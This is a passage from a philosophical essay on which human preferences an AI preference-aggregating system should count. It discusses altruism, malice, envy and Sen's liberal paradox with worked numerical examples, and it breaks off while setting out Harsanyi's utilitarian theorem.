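The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, agrees that external preferences can lead to multiple counting, but thinks Dworkin excludes too many of them. People may be happier because others are doing well, which Ng calls "minding". They may also choose what is better for others even when this reduces their own happiness, which he calls "concerning". The distinction resembles Sen's between sympathy and commitment. Ng wants the total to include minding and leave out concerning.

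Some economists told Ng that pure concern for others doesn't exist, because people who help others must be happier for it. He replies with a thought experiment in which a devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so you can't feel guilt or pride about it. Most people would press the second button, and their own happiness can't be the reason.

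To show why concern for other people's welfare should not count, Ng imagines two people. The first cares only about his own welfare. The second's utility is her own welfare plus half of his.

| Outcome | His welfare | Her welfare | His utility | Her utility | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher under x, but total utility is higher under y. She prefers x, by 8 to 5. Counting her concern for him therefore makes total utility higher under an outcome that she opposes and in which she would lose most of her welfare. One might think it fair to count his welfare one and a half times, since somebody cares about him. Ng compares this with the law on child neglect, which should make sure that children's welfare counts as much as their parents', not more.

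Happiness is different, because it is part of the welfare of the person who feels it. Ng imagines a draw to decide which of two people, S or M, must die. They are alike except that S has no close friends, while M has many relatives who love her and would suffer badly if she died. Most people would hope that M survives. Ng also thinks it absurd to disregard a mother's grief for her dead child as an external preference, when it may hurt her more than starvation would.

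Grief surely matters, but it is uncomfortable that Ng's rule favours people whose families love them. Suppose a charity has one pair of shoes to give to either the boy from the previous section or a boy in a children's home. Either boy would gain 4. If the first boy's mother loves him, she would gain 5.2, so he gets the shoes because the total is 9.2 rather than 4. If she acts only from duty, the rule doesn't count her concern, and the totals are equal. Dworkin would say that a charity following this rule is not treating the boys as equals.

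Both may be right about different things. Ng is right that the glad mother is better off, and an account of how well people's lives are going should reflect that. It doesn't follow that a charity or a government may treat her gladness as a reason to pass over the other boy. Many who hope that M survives would still object if somebody cancelled the draw and chose her. Ng accepts that public decisions may often have to disregard external preferences that affect people's happiness, though his reasons are practical difficulties and side effects, not fairness.

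### Alice and Bob's apartment

Governments often decide on public projects by asking people what they would pay for them and comparing the total with the cost. Altruism can determine whether a project passes this test. In a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay on average about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

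Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, examines whether benefit-cost analysis should count what people would pay for benefits to others. Alice and Bob live together, keep separate budgets, and could move to a larger apartment for another $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. These amounts add up to $300, more than the extra rent, but moving and splitting the rent would leave both worse off. Each would pay $125 for a room worth $100 to them, a loss of $25. Each also cares half as much about the other's loss, which adds $12.50 and brings the total to $37.50. The $300 includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but omits her regret at his rent, and likewise for Bob. If the extra rent is r dollars, each gains 150 − ¾r, which is positive only when the rent is below $200,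 the sum of their private values.

Bergstrom generalises this to people who care about others' well-being as those others see it. If their private values add up to more than a project costs, some way of sharing the cost leaves everyone better off. The converse doesn't always hold, because a rich altruist may gladly take a private loss on a project that helps a poor neighbour, though a gift of money might also please them both. But if no transfer of money alone would please everyone, and people's private values for a little more of a public good add up to less than the extra cost, then under some technical assumptions no increase in that good can please everyone either.

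The result depends on the kind of altruism. Some people care about others' safety but not about what else those others could have done with the money. Nothing then offsets the value they place on others' safety, and Jones-Lee found that the right figure in this case lies between the private value and the full altruistic one. The result also depends on who pays. Affection magnified Alice and Bob's benefits and costs equally because both fell on the two of them. If C had to pay their rent, affection would still magnify their benefits but not C's loss.

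### Children, animals, future people and justice

Double-counting arguments against external preferences assume that the people those preferences concern are already included in the total. Children are included if their own welfare counts fully, and adding their parents' concern would favour the children whose parents care most. But young children cannot explain what is good for them, and their parents can often tell, so a machine that ignored every parental wish would lose much of what it could learn about children. It could instead use a parent's wish as evidence of what the child needs, without giving the child extra weight.

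The total often leaves out animals' welfare. Bergstrom quotes a typical survey question that asks how much a household would pay for a ten per cent increase in the number of whooping cranes. If only humans' welfare is counted, including people's concern for the cranes doesn't count the birds twice, and excluding it gives them a weight of zero. If the concern is included, the birds' fate depends on how much people like them, which puts less striking species at a disadvantage. Counting animals' welfare directly would be fairer to them, but it would not replace people's wish that whooping cranes continue to exist, which is different from wanting any particular crane to have a good life.

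The wording of such surveys also matters, because some people will say what they would give if the cranes depended on them alone, and others what tax they would accept if everyone paid it. Bergstrom thinks the second is the right question. In a follow-up to one wildlife survey, about 40 per cent of respondents said they would pay to do their fair share. Others wanted the pleasure of knowing that the animals existed or that they had contributed. Ng would count these pleasures. The wish to do one's share is a moral view about one's own conduct, like the recycler's, and Chang would count it.

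Future people cannot state preferences either, and if they count only through living people's concern for them, their weight depends on how many people are alive. Suppose the total covers a million living people, and each puts a weight of 1/100,000 on the utility of someone who will be born next century. Ignoring the living people's concern for anyone else, the future person's utility has a weight of 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10, ten times that of a living person. With a population of ten thousand, it would be one tenth. Nobody in either population thinks that a future person matters ten times or a tenth as much as they do. To give future people equal weight, a designer has to estimate their welfare and include it in the total directly.

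A preference for justice is not always a concern for any particular person's welfare, so the total may include no other preference that matches it. When Dworkin's essay appeared, a reader named Michael Winger objected that the case for welfare programmes, or for any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books that nobody could be a liberal without having some external preferences. He objected only to justifying a policy by the number of people who favour it. A welfare programme may satisfy more self-regarding preferences than its absence would, or fairness may require it, and either can be true even if most people in the country oppose the programme. This is a good answer for someone who has a theory of justice, but a machine whose only objective is to satisfy preferences has no such theory. If it ignores what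 people want for reasons of justice, it will maximise the sum of what they want for themselves.

### What to add up and what to learn from

If a machine added together Russell's billions of models of what each person prefers, the total would reflect who loves whom, even without separate data on this. People's choices reflect their affections, so the fitted models would already contain W, and each person's good would enter the total with the weight c(j). No designer would have chosen these weights, which would favour popular people over lonely ones. Prejudice would enter in the same way, as it did when Texas law firms asked for white lawyers because their clients preferred them.

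Villin and Dimitrakakis's method separates people's own rewards from their altruism, so a designer could add up only the former. The total would then no longer favor people who are well liked. But it would also leave out whatever people want for the sake of justice, and their concern for anyone whose rewards the machine hasn't measured, which could include infants, animals and future people. An assistant working for one person, like the machine that shops for the mother, has less reason to make this separation.

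How a designer should treat a preference also depends on why the person expressed it. Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, quotes the economist James Meade's ideal of citizens who act "selfishly in the market place and altruistically at the ballot box". A machine observing these citizens could learn from their purchases what is good for each of them, and from their votes what they think is good for everyone. Adding the votes to the purchases would treat a citizen's opinion about what is good for everyone as one of that citizen's own interests.

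Paid labellers who compare a language model's answers are in much the same position as Meade's voters. The labellers usually have no stake in the answer, so a designer who discarded external preferences would have few ratings left to train on. A designer who keeps the ratings and treats them as opinions has to decide how far to trust each labeller's judgement, and the strength of a labeller's feelings is a poor guide to that.

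## Should malicious and envious preferences count?

Some external preferences are hostile. A sadist wants another person to suffer, and an envious man wants his neighbour to have less. If a machine adds up everyone's preferences, weighted by strength, these wishes count in the same way as wishes for food or shelter, and enough of them together can outweigh a victim's wish to be left alone.

### A disliked minority and a licensed torturer

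Bernard Williams describes such a case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. A society contains a small racial minority that does the other citizens no harm, and perhaps some slight good. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable to see these people, or even to know they are there. Campaigns to change the majority's feelings would be slow and probably fail. Someone proposes removing the minority. If it is small enough and the prejudice severe enough, removing it may increase the sum of everyone's satisfaction.

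Chang retells a case that Sen uses to separate the source of a satisfaction from its size. In one outcome, the government taxes a richer person and gives the money to a poorer one. In another, it lets the poorer person torture the richer, which the poorer person enjoys. Sen stipulates that each person ends up with the same utility either way. With invented numbers, the poorer person might go from 4 to 8 and the richer from 10 to 7, so the total rises from 14 to 15 in both outcomes. A welfarist, Sen's term for someone who judges outcomes by people's utilities alone, has to rank the two equally. This is true even of a welfarist who cares about equality as well as the total, because the utilities are 8 and 7 in both.

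### Intensity and numbers

The philosopher R. M. Hare accepts what these cases imply but denies that it matters. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he grants that it would be right to satisfy a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around if that desire were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. But he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire. He argues that a sadist's victims normally suffer more than the sadist enjoys, that sadists can often find other pleasures or even recover, and that letting them have their way would have enormous side effects. Hare also thinks our horror at the imagined cases proves little, because moral intuitions come from an upbringing that prepares people for ordinary life, not for such extreme cases.

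Chang replies that the Nazi's passion can be quite ordinary if there are enough Nazis. Suppose that some cruelty costs its victim 500 and gives each of N onlookers 1. The total favours the cruelty once N exceeds 500. It may seem enough to give malicious pleasure less weight. If the victim loses L, each onlooker gains g, and malice has a weight of d, the cruelty passes when

N > L / (d · g).

Discounting malice tenfold, so that d is 1/10, raises the threshold from 500 to 5,000. To keep it above the world's population of about eight billion, a designer would have to divide malicious pleasure by more than 16 million, and a crueller crowd or a smaller harm would require a larger divisor. Only a weight of zero removes the threshold. In a 1988 essay on malevolent preferences, which Chang cites, Harsanyi conceded that if everyone's preferences count and the Nazis outnumber the Jews by enough, killing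 all the Jews would maximise social utility.

Hare thought that the necessary ratio of people with hostile preferences to victims would be unrealistic. That is doubtful when there are very few victims, since a video of one person's humiliation can now reach millions of viewers. Chang adds that hostile preferences can also do damage in less extreme cases by tipping a balance that is already close, as it might be over an immigration quota or a law that discriminates against gay people. Hare also hoped that hostile desires would fade if institutions refused to indulge them. Perhaps they would, but most of us would oppose genocide even if we knew that the hatred behind it was permanent.

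Hare's appeal to upbringing helps even less with a machine. He contrasts the simple principles people should live by with the thinking of an archangel, who knows all the facts and works out the best action in each case. The archangel would not teach his children to calculate as he does, because they would lack the time and information and would deceive themselves in their own favour. A machine that added up everyone's preferences before each decision would be using the archangel's method, and it would act on the result even in strange cases. A designer could give it simple principles to follow instead, but it would then no longer maximise total preference satisfaction in each decision.

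### Harsanyi's exclusion

Williams suggests that a consistent utilitarian should ignore the majority's discomfort completely. Before their feelings are counted, removing the minority hurts some people and helps nobody, so distress at the minority's presence is irrational by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who noticed this distress in himself would discount it, so he should also discount it in other people.

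Williams points out a drawback of this remedy. In another of his examples, a man called Jim must either kill one captive himself or let someone else kill twenty. If the sum without Jim's feelings favours his killing the one captive, his horror at doing so is irrational by the same standard and counts for nothing. The remedy also fails to exclude some malice, because it covers only feelings that stem from people's views. A sadist may simply enjoy his victim's pain, without any view about what the victim deserves.

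Harsanyi's exclusion does cover the sadist. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, which Sen and Williams reprint, he first replaces people's actual preferences with their informed ones. This would remove hatred that depends on a false belief, but some people would still wish others harm if they knew all the facts. Harsanyi therefore also excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from social utility, the total that he thinks morality should maximise. He does so because he thinks our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counts the spiteful person as a member of the moral community, but excludes the hostile part of his personality when defining social utility.

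Harsanyi can exclude the sadist's preference without denying that satisfying it gives the sadist what he wants, or even makes him better off. The exclusion is therefore consistent with Harsanyi's deference to Peter, the young man who chose history over mathematics. Peter's choice determines what is good for Peter, and the sadist's preference may likewise determine what is good for the sadist, but that gives nobody else a reason to satisfy it.

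At this stage Harsanyi excluded only hostile preferences. His "personal preferences" include a person's concern for others, and he expects people to care more about their family and friends than about strangers. A mother's wish for her son to have shoes therefore counts, while a neighbour's wish for him to go barefoot does not. The appeal to goodwill supports treating these wishes differently, but Dworkin's appeal to equal concern does not. By 1988 Harsanyi had accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion.

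### What a weight of zero changes

In his 2019 slides, Russell makes an exception to his rule that a machine should realise human preferences. Under the heading "Nasty", he proposes to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", and lists sadism, pride and envy. By negative altruism he means putting a negative weight on other people's good, which makes an envious person suffer when others are ahead and a proud person enjoy it when others are behind.

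A model with two people shows what the exception does. Let g again be the good that a person gets from their own life, and suppose that A and B each want to be ahead of the other as much as they want anything for themselves:

u(A) = g(A) − g(B)

u(B) = g(B) − g(A)

The two utilities always add up to zero, so nothing that happens to A and B can change the total. If Russell's machine gives the negative terms no weight, the total becomes g(A) + g(B).

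| What happens | Change in A's utility | Change in B's utility | Change in total, envy counted | Change in total, envy zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Only A gains 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| A gives up 1 to destroy 5 of B's | +4 | −4 | 0 | −6 |

If the total includes envious preferences, the machine's objective scores feeding both people the same as starving both. It also doesn't score an outcome lower when A accepts a loss to ruin B.

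Milder envy has a less obvious effect. If A and B each put a weight of −½ on the other's good, the total is half of g(A) + g(B). A unit of good for either of them adds only ½, while a unit for someone who neither feels nor attracts envy adds 1. A machine that counted envy would therefore favor that person over the envious pair. Leaving out the envy gives A's and B's own good full weight again.

Two envious people may not want a machine to ignore their envy. Suppose each puts a weight of −2 on the other's good. If both lose 1, each is 1 worse off personally but gains 2 from the other's loss, so both would rather be poorer together. A machine that gives their envy no weight would not choose this outcome, which violates the unanimity principle that an option everyone prefers should rank higher. Anyone who adopts Russell's proposal has to accept this violation.

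### Filters on inputs and outputs

Rights are a more familiar way to protect people from hostile majorities. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), calls rights a filter on outputs, because they rule out certain decisions however much people want them. Harsanyi and Russell propose filters on inputs, which leave certain preferences out before anyone adds up the rest. Goodin calls this laundering preferences.

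Goodin prefers to filter preferences before they are combined. A right of residence would stop officials from expelling Williams's minority, but the majority's dislike would still count when those officials chose where to put the next sewage works. Goodin also thinks that a state disrespects its citizens by treating other people's wish to degrade them as a reason, even if a right then blocks the result.

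He hopes to justify the filter from people's own preferences, without importing anyone else's values, and he offers five grounds:

- People's choices can misrepresent what they want, for instance when they choose in ignorance.
- People sometimes wish that they did not have a desire, as when someone is ashamed of his envy.
- People may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes on condition that others do the same.
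- A preference can conflict with what the person's other preferences logically imply.
- Some preferences are at odds with the purpose of adding preferences up.

These grounds work for many everyday cases, but most of them do not apply to Williams's majority. Its members know what they want, are not ashamed of it, and do not need forbearance from a minority too weak to trouble them. Goodin admits that when a majority protects people whose forbearance it will never need, only its moral principles can explain why.

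Goodin tries to use the fourth ground against the committed sadist. He argues that the sadist gets more pleasure from kicking a man than a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. Since the sadist's pleasure depends on that recognition, Goodin infers that he implicitly prefers public policy to uphold it. But a sadist could want policy to uphold everybody's dignity except his victim's, and if he simply enjoys screams, his pleasure doesn't depend on dignity at all.

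The remaining reason to exclude malicious preferences comes from the purpose of adding preferences up, and here Goodin relies on Harsanyi. Harsanyi wrote that human sympathy can't require anyone to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if a great many of them would enjoy it intensely. I think this is the right reason to exclude malice, but it is a moral reason, and a machine could not have found it in a record of what people prefer. Goodin himself expects that a thorough filter may need ideals from outside people's preferences.

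### Envy, unfairness and prejudice

Harsanyi had no general test for which preferences to exclude. In a note he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's view that we must respect only people's legitimate interests. Nelson gave no clear criterion for legitimacy, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion, saying that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward. Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, doubts that utilitarians like Harsanyi can consistently exclude any preferences, since they treat all satisfactions as the same in kind. The appeal to sympathy answers part of this doubt, because it concerns which satisfactions others have reason to promote, but it doesn't give a designer a general test for which preferences to exclude.

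Envy is the hardest item on Harsanyi's list. Suppose a hospital pays a female porter less than a male porter for the same work because she is a woman. Her preference for equal pay is self-regarding, so it counts. She would also rather nobody got this year's bonus than see it go only to him. This technically counts as envy, since she gains nothing when he loses the bonus, but she has a fair complaint about how the hospital treats her. Harsanyi's list also includes resentment, which people commonly feel when somebody has wronged them. If a filter removed both, the only part of her complaint left for the AI to consider would be her wish for more money, which everyone has.

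Hare would keep envy in the total for a different reason. He says inequality breeds "envy, hatred and malice", which make people miserable and so give utilitarians a reason to favour equality. His other reason for favouring equality is that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That reason would still hold if envious preferences were excluded, but it would not help the porter if she and her colleague were both well off.

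Prejudice causes the opposite problem, because it can pass through the filter as a preference about one's own life, like the white student's wish for white classmates. A member of Williams's majority might say that he has nothing against the minority and just wants to feel at ease in his own street. Chang notes that if the "goods" a person can enjoy include the satisfaction of external preferences, then every external preference is also a personal one. Because he counts moral views about a person's own life, he accepts that a wish not to come across pornography is a legitimate reason to restrict its public display. The wish not to come across the minority has the same form. The two differ because clearing a street of its residents wrongs them, while hiding a poster wrongs nobody. To recognize that difference, the machine would need a view about what people owe one another.

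According to Riley, Harsanyi conceded in 1992 that the self-regarding and external parts of a preference may be inseparable. He suggested that utilitarians could instead classify some choices as morally impermissible based on their content, and refuse to count those. This might deal with the man in the street, but utilitarians would need moral rules to decide which choices are impermissible.

People can also learn to get around the filter. As a practical measure, Goodin proposes extending the rules against insults in parliamentary debate, which now protect members and the head of state, to citizens in general. He admits that legislators could still pass racist measures if they gave other reasons for them. If a machine discarded openly hostile statements, hostile people would likewise learn to make politer ones.

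### Spite, rivalry and punishment

A machine that learns from behaviour has to recognise malice in what people do. Experiments suggest malice is common enough to matter. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, an essay on why people harm others even when it also hurts them, describes a game called Joy of Destruction. In its basic form, two players get $10 each, and each may pay $1 to burn $5 of the other's money. Someone who cares only about their own money would never do this. If both burn, each leaves with $4 instead of $10.

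Sebastian Prediger and colleagues ran a game of this kind with livestock herders in southern Namibia. About 23% of herders from high-yield rangelands destroyed their partner's money, compared with 40% of those from low-yield rangelands. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that scarcity makes people spiteful. If scarcity does have this effect, some of the malice an AI recorded during a drought would disappear when the drought ended, and Hare would be partly right that hostile desires can change.

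A player may burn her partner's money for different reasons. The simplest is that she values each dollar he loses at more than 20 cents of her own. She may only want to win, since burning turns a 10–10 tie into a 9–5 lead. Or she may expect her partner to burn her money and want to retaliate. An experimenter could separate these motives by changing the game. If the player starts $6 ahead, she doesn't need to burn to win, and if she knows that her partner cannot burn, she has no reason to retaliate. A player who still burns when both conditions hold is probably spiteful.

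Outside a laboratory, nobody changes the payoffs to separate one motive from another. Spite, rivalry and the wish to punish could all appear as a negative λ in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model of altruism. Russell's rule would then set all three to zero, including the anger of people who pay to punish a cheat. Edge's essay treats such punishment as the opposite of spite, because it enforces a norm that benefits others. To distinguish the two, a machine would need information about what the other person had done and whether it was wrong.

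Wanting to rank above others is sometimes self-interested. The essay reports a finding by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues that people near the bottom of the income distribution oppose redistribution because they fear that those below will catch up or overtake them. Russell would give no weight to the pride of someone who just enjoys looking down on poorer people. But if the person in last place is also last in line for housing, wanting to avoid last place is as self-regarding as wanting a home.

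Even a perfect filter for malice would not protect every victim. Edward Miguel found that in rural Tanzania the murder of supposed witches doubles when crops fail. The victims are typically elderly women, killed by relatives who blame them for the failed harvest, but each death also leaves one fewer person to feed. The relatives would still be hungry if they had no false beliefs or ill will. If a death took 500 units of welfare from the victim and gave 501 people one unit each in extra bread, it would raise the total, just as the onlookers' cruelty did, and a filter on hostile preferences would make no difference.

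## Can people keep control of their own lives if everyone's preferences count?

Filtering out hostile preferences doesn't protect people from preferences that are merely strong or widely shared. A simpler protection is to give each person the final say over a few private matters, such as what to read or what colour to paint their walls. But Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a little of this liberty can conflict with the unanimity principle.

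### One copy of a book

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. They rank the three possible outcomes as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude doesn't want to read the book, but he minds even more if Lewd enjoys it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like Prude's embarrassment even more. Now give each man the last word on whether he himself reads:

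1. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by unanimity "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever outcome a planner picks, another one ranks above it.

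The third line depends on what each man thinks about the other's reading. If neither cared, both would prefer "Lewd reads" to "Prude reads", and the ranking would run from "Lewd reads" through "nobody reads" to "Prude reads" without a circle. The circle returns only if both men care. If only Prude minds what the other man reads, for example, Lewd would rather read the book himself, so they no longer both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads".

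*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two men's choices are not independent, since at most one of them can read a single copy. A second copy would let both read, but the same three outcomes would still form a circle. The men would also face a prisoner's dilemma, because if each decided only for himself, Lewd would read alone, although both would prefer Prude to read alone.

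A machine that adds up preferences avoids the circle because numerical totals can always be ranked. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit of preference satisfaction if he reads the book and 2 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if Prude does. The totals are 0 if nobody reads it, −1 if Lewd does and +1 if Prude does. The machine therefore gives the book to Prude, who doesn't want to read it, instead of Lewd, who does.

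### What the theorem assumes

Sen's theorem says that no procedure for combining preferences can meet four conditions at once:

- It works for any rankings that people might have, including Prude's and Lewd's.
- It obeys the unanimity principle, which supplies the third line of the argument.
- At least two people each have the last word on at least one pair of options, which supplies the first two lines.
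- Some available option is always best, meaning that no other ranks above it. A circle breaks this condition.

Geist's lecture slides *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009) give the general proof in three cases. If two people both decide the same pair, they can disagree. If their pairs share one option, as "nobody reads" is shared here, they can have rankings like Prude's and Lewd's. In the third case the pairs share no option, so one person decides between X and Y and the other between Z and W. Let the first person rank them W, X, Y, Z and the second Y, Z, W, X. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, the first person puts X above Y, and the second puts Z above W. The combined ranking then goes in a circle, from W to X to Y to Z and back to W.

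The liberty condition is very weak, since a liberal would want people to control far more than one pair of options. The last condition is weak too, because it asks only for a best option and not for the fully consistent ranking that Arrow's theorem requires. Geist shows that dropping this last condition and comparing options only two at a time doesn't solve the problem, which returns when all the options are available. Lewd's choice rules out "nobody reads", Prude's rules out "Prude reads", and unanimity rules out "Lewd reads", so no option remains.

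Assuming that people won't have such preferences is also hard to justify, since the example needs only two nosy people. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends the paradox to the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are free only if others lack the power to interfere with them at will. It argues that restricting preferences doesn't easily avoid the paradox there either. That seems right, since a man who can read what he likes only because his neighbours happen not to mind doesn't have much control over his reading.

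### Counting only wishes about one's own life

Sen gave up unanimity as a universal rule. He thought someone judging from outside could decide not to count certain parts of a person's preferences. If only the men's wishes about their own reading count toward unanimity, the third line no longer applies and Lewd gets the book.

Applying this restriction requires knowing why people rank outcomes as they do, and Geist notes that the evidence of their motives is only indirect. Prude may object to Lewd reading a "dangerous" book because he is nosy, or because he is afraid of how Lewd will behave afterwards. The restriction can also overrule a generous choice that people agree on. Suppose a couple want to give their holiday money to a flood appeal, though each would personally enjoy the holiday more. Their self-regarding preferences both favour the holiday, so a machine that counted only those would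 rank it above the gift they both want to make.

Sen also considered letting people restrict their own preferences. Lewd might enjoy the thought of Prude blushing over the book, but think that what Prude reads is none of his business and want that opinion to count instead of his preference. Chang adds that one such person is enough to break the unanimity, and that it can be a different person each time. Sen's approach avoids the couple's problem because no one else discounts the couple's generosity. It doesn't help in a society where everyone wants their preferences about other people's lives to count.

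### Rights that come before the ranking

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, thought Sen had misdescribed rights by treating a person's right to choose between two options as a right to determine which one society ranks higher. On Nozick's view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and the social ranking then covers only the possibilities that remain. If someone with a right to live in either New York or Massachusetts picks Massachusetts, society no longer ranks outcomes in which they live in New York. In Sen's example, once Lewd chooses to read the book and Prude chooses not to, only one outcome remains.

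An example that Geist takes from the economist Wulf Gaertner and others supports Nozick. Ann and Ben each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. Ann wants to match, and she wears blue to avoid her worst outcome, which is wearing white while Ben wears blue. Ben wants to differ, and he wears white to avoid his worst outcome, which is both wearing blue. Ann would have preferred both to wear white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in the colour of her own shirt. By Sen's liberty condition, her preference should have prevailed, yet nobody interfered with her choice. A right protects a person's control over their own shirt, but doesn't guarantee them the better of two outcomes. According to Suzumura, Nozick's remark inspired a series of theories that describe rights in this way, as moves open to each player in a game.

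Nozick escapes the contradiction, but Prude and Lewd still end up with an outcome that both like less than another. Somebody also has to decide which matters are private. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to training language models, using an example with two raters and three possible answers to whether a political party is fascist. It treats one rater's preference as decisive for certain pairs of answers. But whether a party is fascist isn't any rater's private business, so it is hard to see what liberty the other rater would violate. The theorem applies more naturally to a system that controls what someone reads or watches.

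### Trading the book away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed keeping both rights but letting people waive them. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. Both prefer the result, and neither loses a right against his will. Stopping them might even seem illiberal. The political philosopher Brian Barry, as Chang quotes him, held that liberalism protects a private sphere "against unwanted interference, not against use in trading with others". On this view, a busybody may offer his neighbour a deal, but his wishes about the neighbour's life give nobody else a reason to interfere in it.

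Such a deal is hard to enforce. Sen pointed out that Lewd can't be sure Prude will actually read the book. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) observes that if Lewd picked up another copy a week later, the state would have to make him pay a penalty, and imprison him if he refused. Chang credits Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, with showing how dishonest parties can manipulate Gibbard's scheme. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, adds that the usual defence of free contracts assumes we know what "voluntary" means. If Lewd is Prude's landlord, for example, Prude may not have signed voluntarily.

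Chang replies that these are obstacles to making the trade and don't show that it would be undesirable. This is fair, and Sen agreed that people should generally be able to trade rights of this kind, but he still questioned whether they would want to. Suppose Lewd refuses because he believes in minding his own business, even though the deal would make him happier. Sen would say that the conflict with unanimity remains, if unanimity is about happiness. In Chang's view there is no longer a conflict, because Lewd prefers, all things considered, not to trade, and nobody else is entitled to insist on his happiness.

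Chang builds the possibility of trade into a general rule. External preferences count when everyone prefers one outcome to another, but a planner may exclude them when somebody would lose. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell find such a rule odd. If one reform benefits everyone, with one person gaining only a penny, and a second is identical except that this person loses a penny, Chang's rule could count the others' external preferences in favour of the first and ignore them for the second. He answers that only the second reform requires someone to make a sacrifice, however small, for other people's wishes. That is a good reason to treat the reforms differently, but a machine that estimates preferences will rarely be accurate to a penny, so it would have to ask the person concerned when their gain or loss is close to zero.

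### A shared media system

Suppose Prude and Lewd share a house, and a media system controls both their screens. Their subscription lets them play an explicit drama series on one screen at a time. The men rank the outcomes as they did for the book, and the system has these rankings.

| Rule the system follows | Whose screen plays the series | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, or the highest total in the example above | Prude's | Both men's rankings, or their strengths |
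| Sen's restriction | Lewd's | Which wishes concern a man's own viewing |
| Nozick's prior rights | Lewd's | Which choices belong to whom |
| Gibbard's trade, or Chang's version | Lewd's, unless both agree to swap | Whether both have freely agreed |

The first row is the troubling one. The system can truthfully report that both men prefer its decision to letting Lewd watch, but this is a poor reason for putting the series on Prude's screen. Prude would most like nobody to watch it. He prefers watching it himself only because he finds Lewd watching it worse, and the system uses this aversion to justify imposing something else he doesn't want.

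The description "Prude watches" also doesn't specify who decided that he should. He may be willing to watch the series as his side of a bargain but furious if the system starts it unasked. If so, "Prude watches because he agreed" and "Prude watches because the system made him" are different outcomes, and he may rank the second below "Lewd watches". The unanimous preference then disappears. If the system infers a preference for the first outcome but brings about the second, it may satisfy Lewd, but it doesn't satisfy Prude.

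Nozick objects that the system could not impose the best outcome and still leave the men free within it, because it would have to stop their choices from changing that outcome. It would have to block Lewd every time he tried to open the series and switch the series back on every time Prude switched it off.

In a town of several thousand people, unanimity would be rare, but a system that maximised a total could still override Lewd if enough neighbours each minded slightly that he watched. Chang's rule can ignore the neighbours here, because Lewd would be the one to lose. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a weighted total can respect a liberty condition covering only choices that don't affect anyone else's utility. But this would not protect Lewd, because the condition doesn't cover his choice if even one neighbour minds.

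Gibbard's trade is the best of these rules for a household, because it lets both men have what they prefer if they really want it. A media system should probably let either man cancel the trade, even though it could solve Sen's enforcement problem by locking Lewd out and checking that Prude is watching. Prude may then give up after one episode, and both will end up with an outcome they like less than the one they agreed on. That seems acceptable because it leaves each man in charge of his own screen, whereas an enforced trade would require a machine that keeps playing a programme after Prude has asked it to stop.

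## Must a rational combined objective be a weighted sum?

Adding up Prude's and Lewd's preferences avoids Sen's circle, but a designer could also combine people's utilities into one score by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in 1955. He proved that if each person's preferences and the combined objective all follow expected utility theory, and the objective respects unanimity, then the objective must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

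### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about choices between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Preferences follow expected utility theory if they meet three conditions:

- They rank every pair of lotteries, possibly as equals, and never go round in a circle.
- If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.

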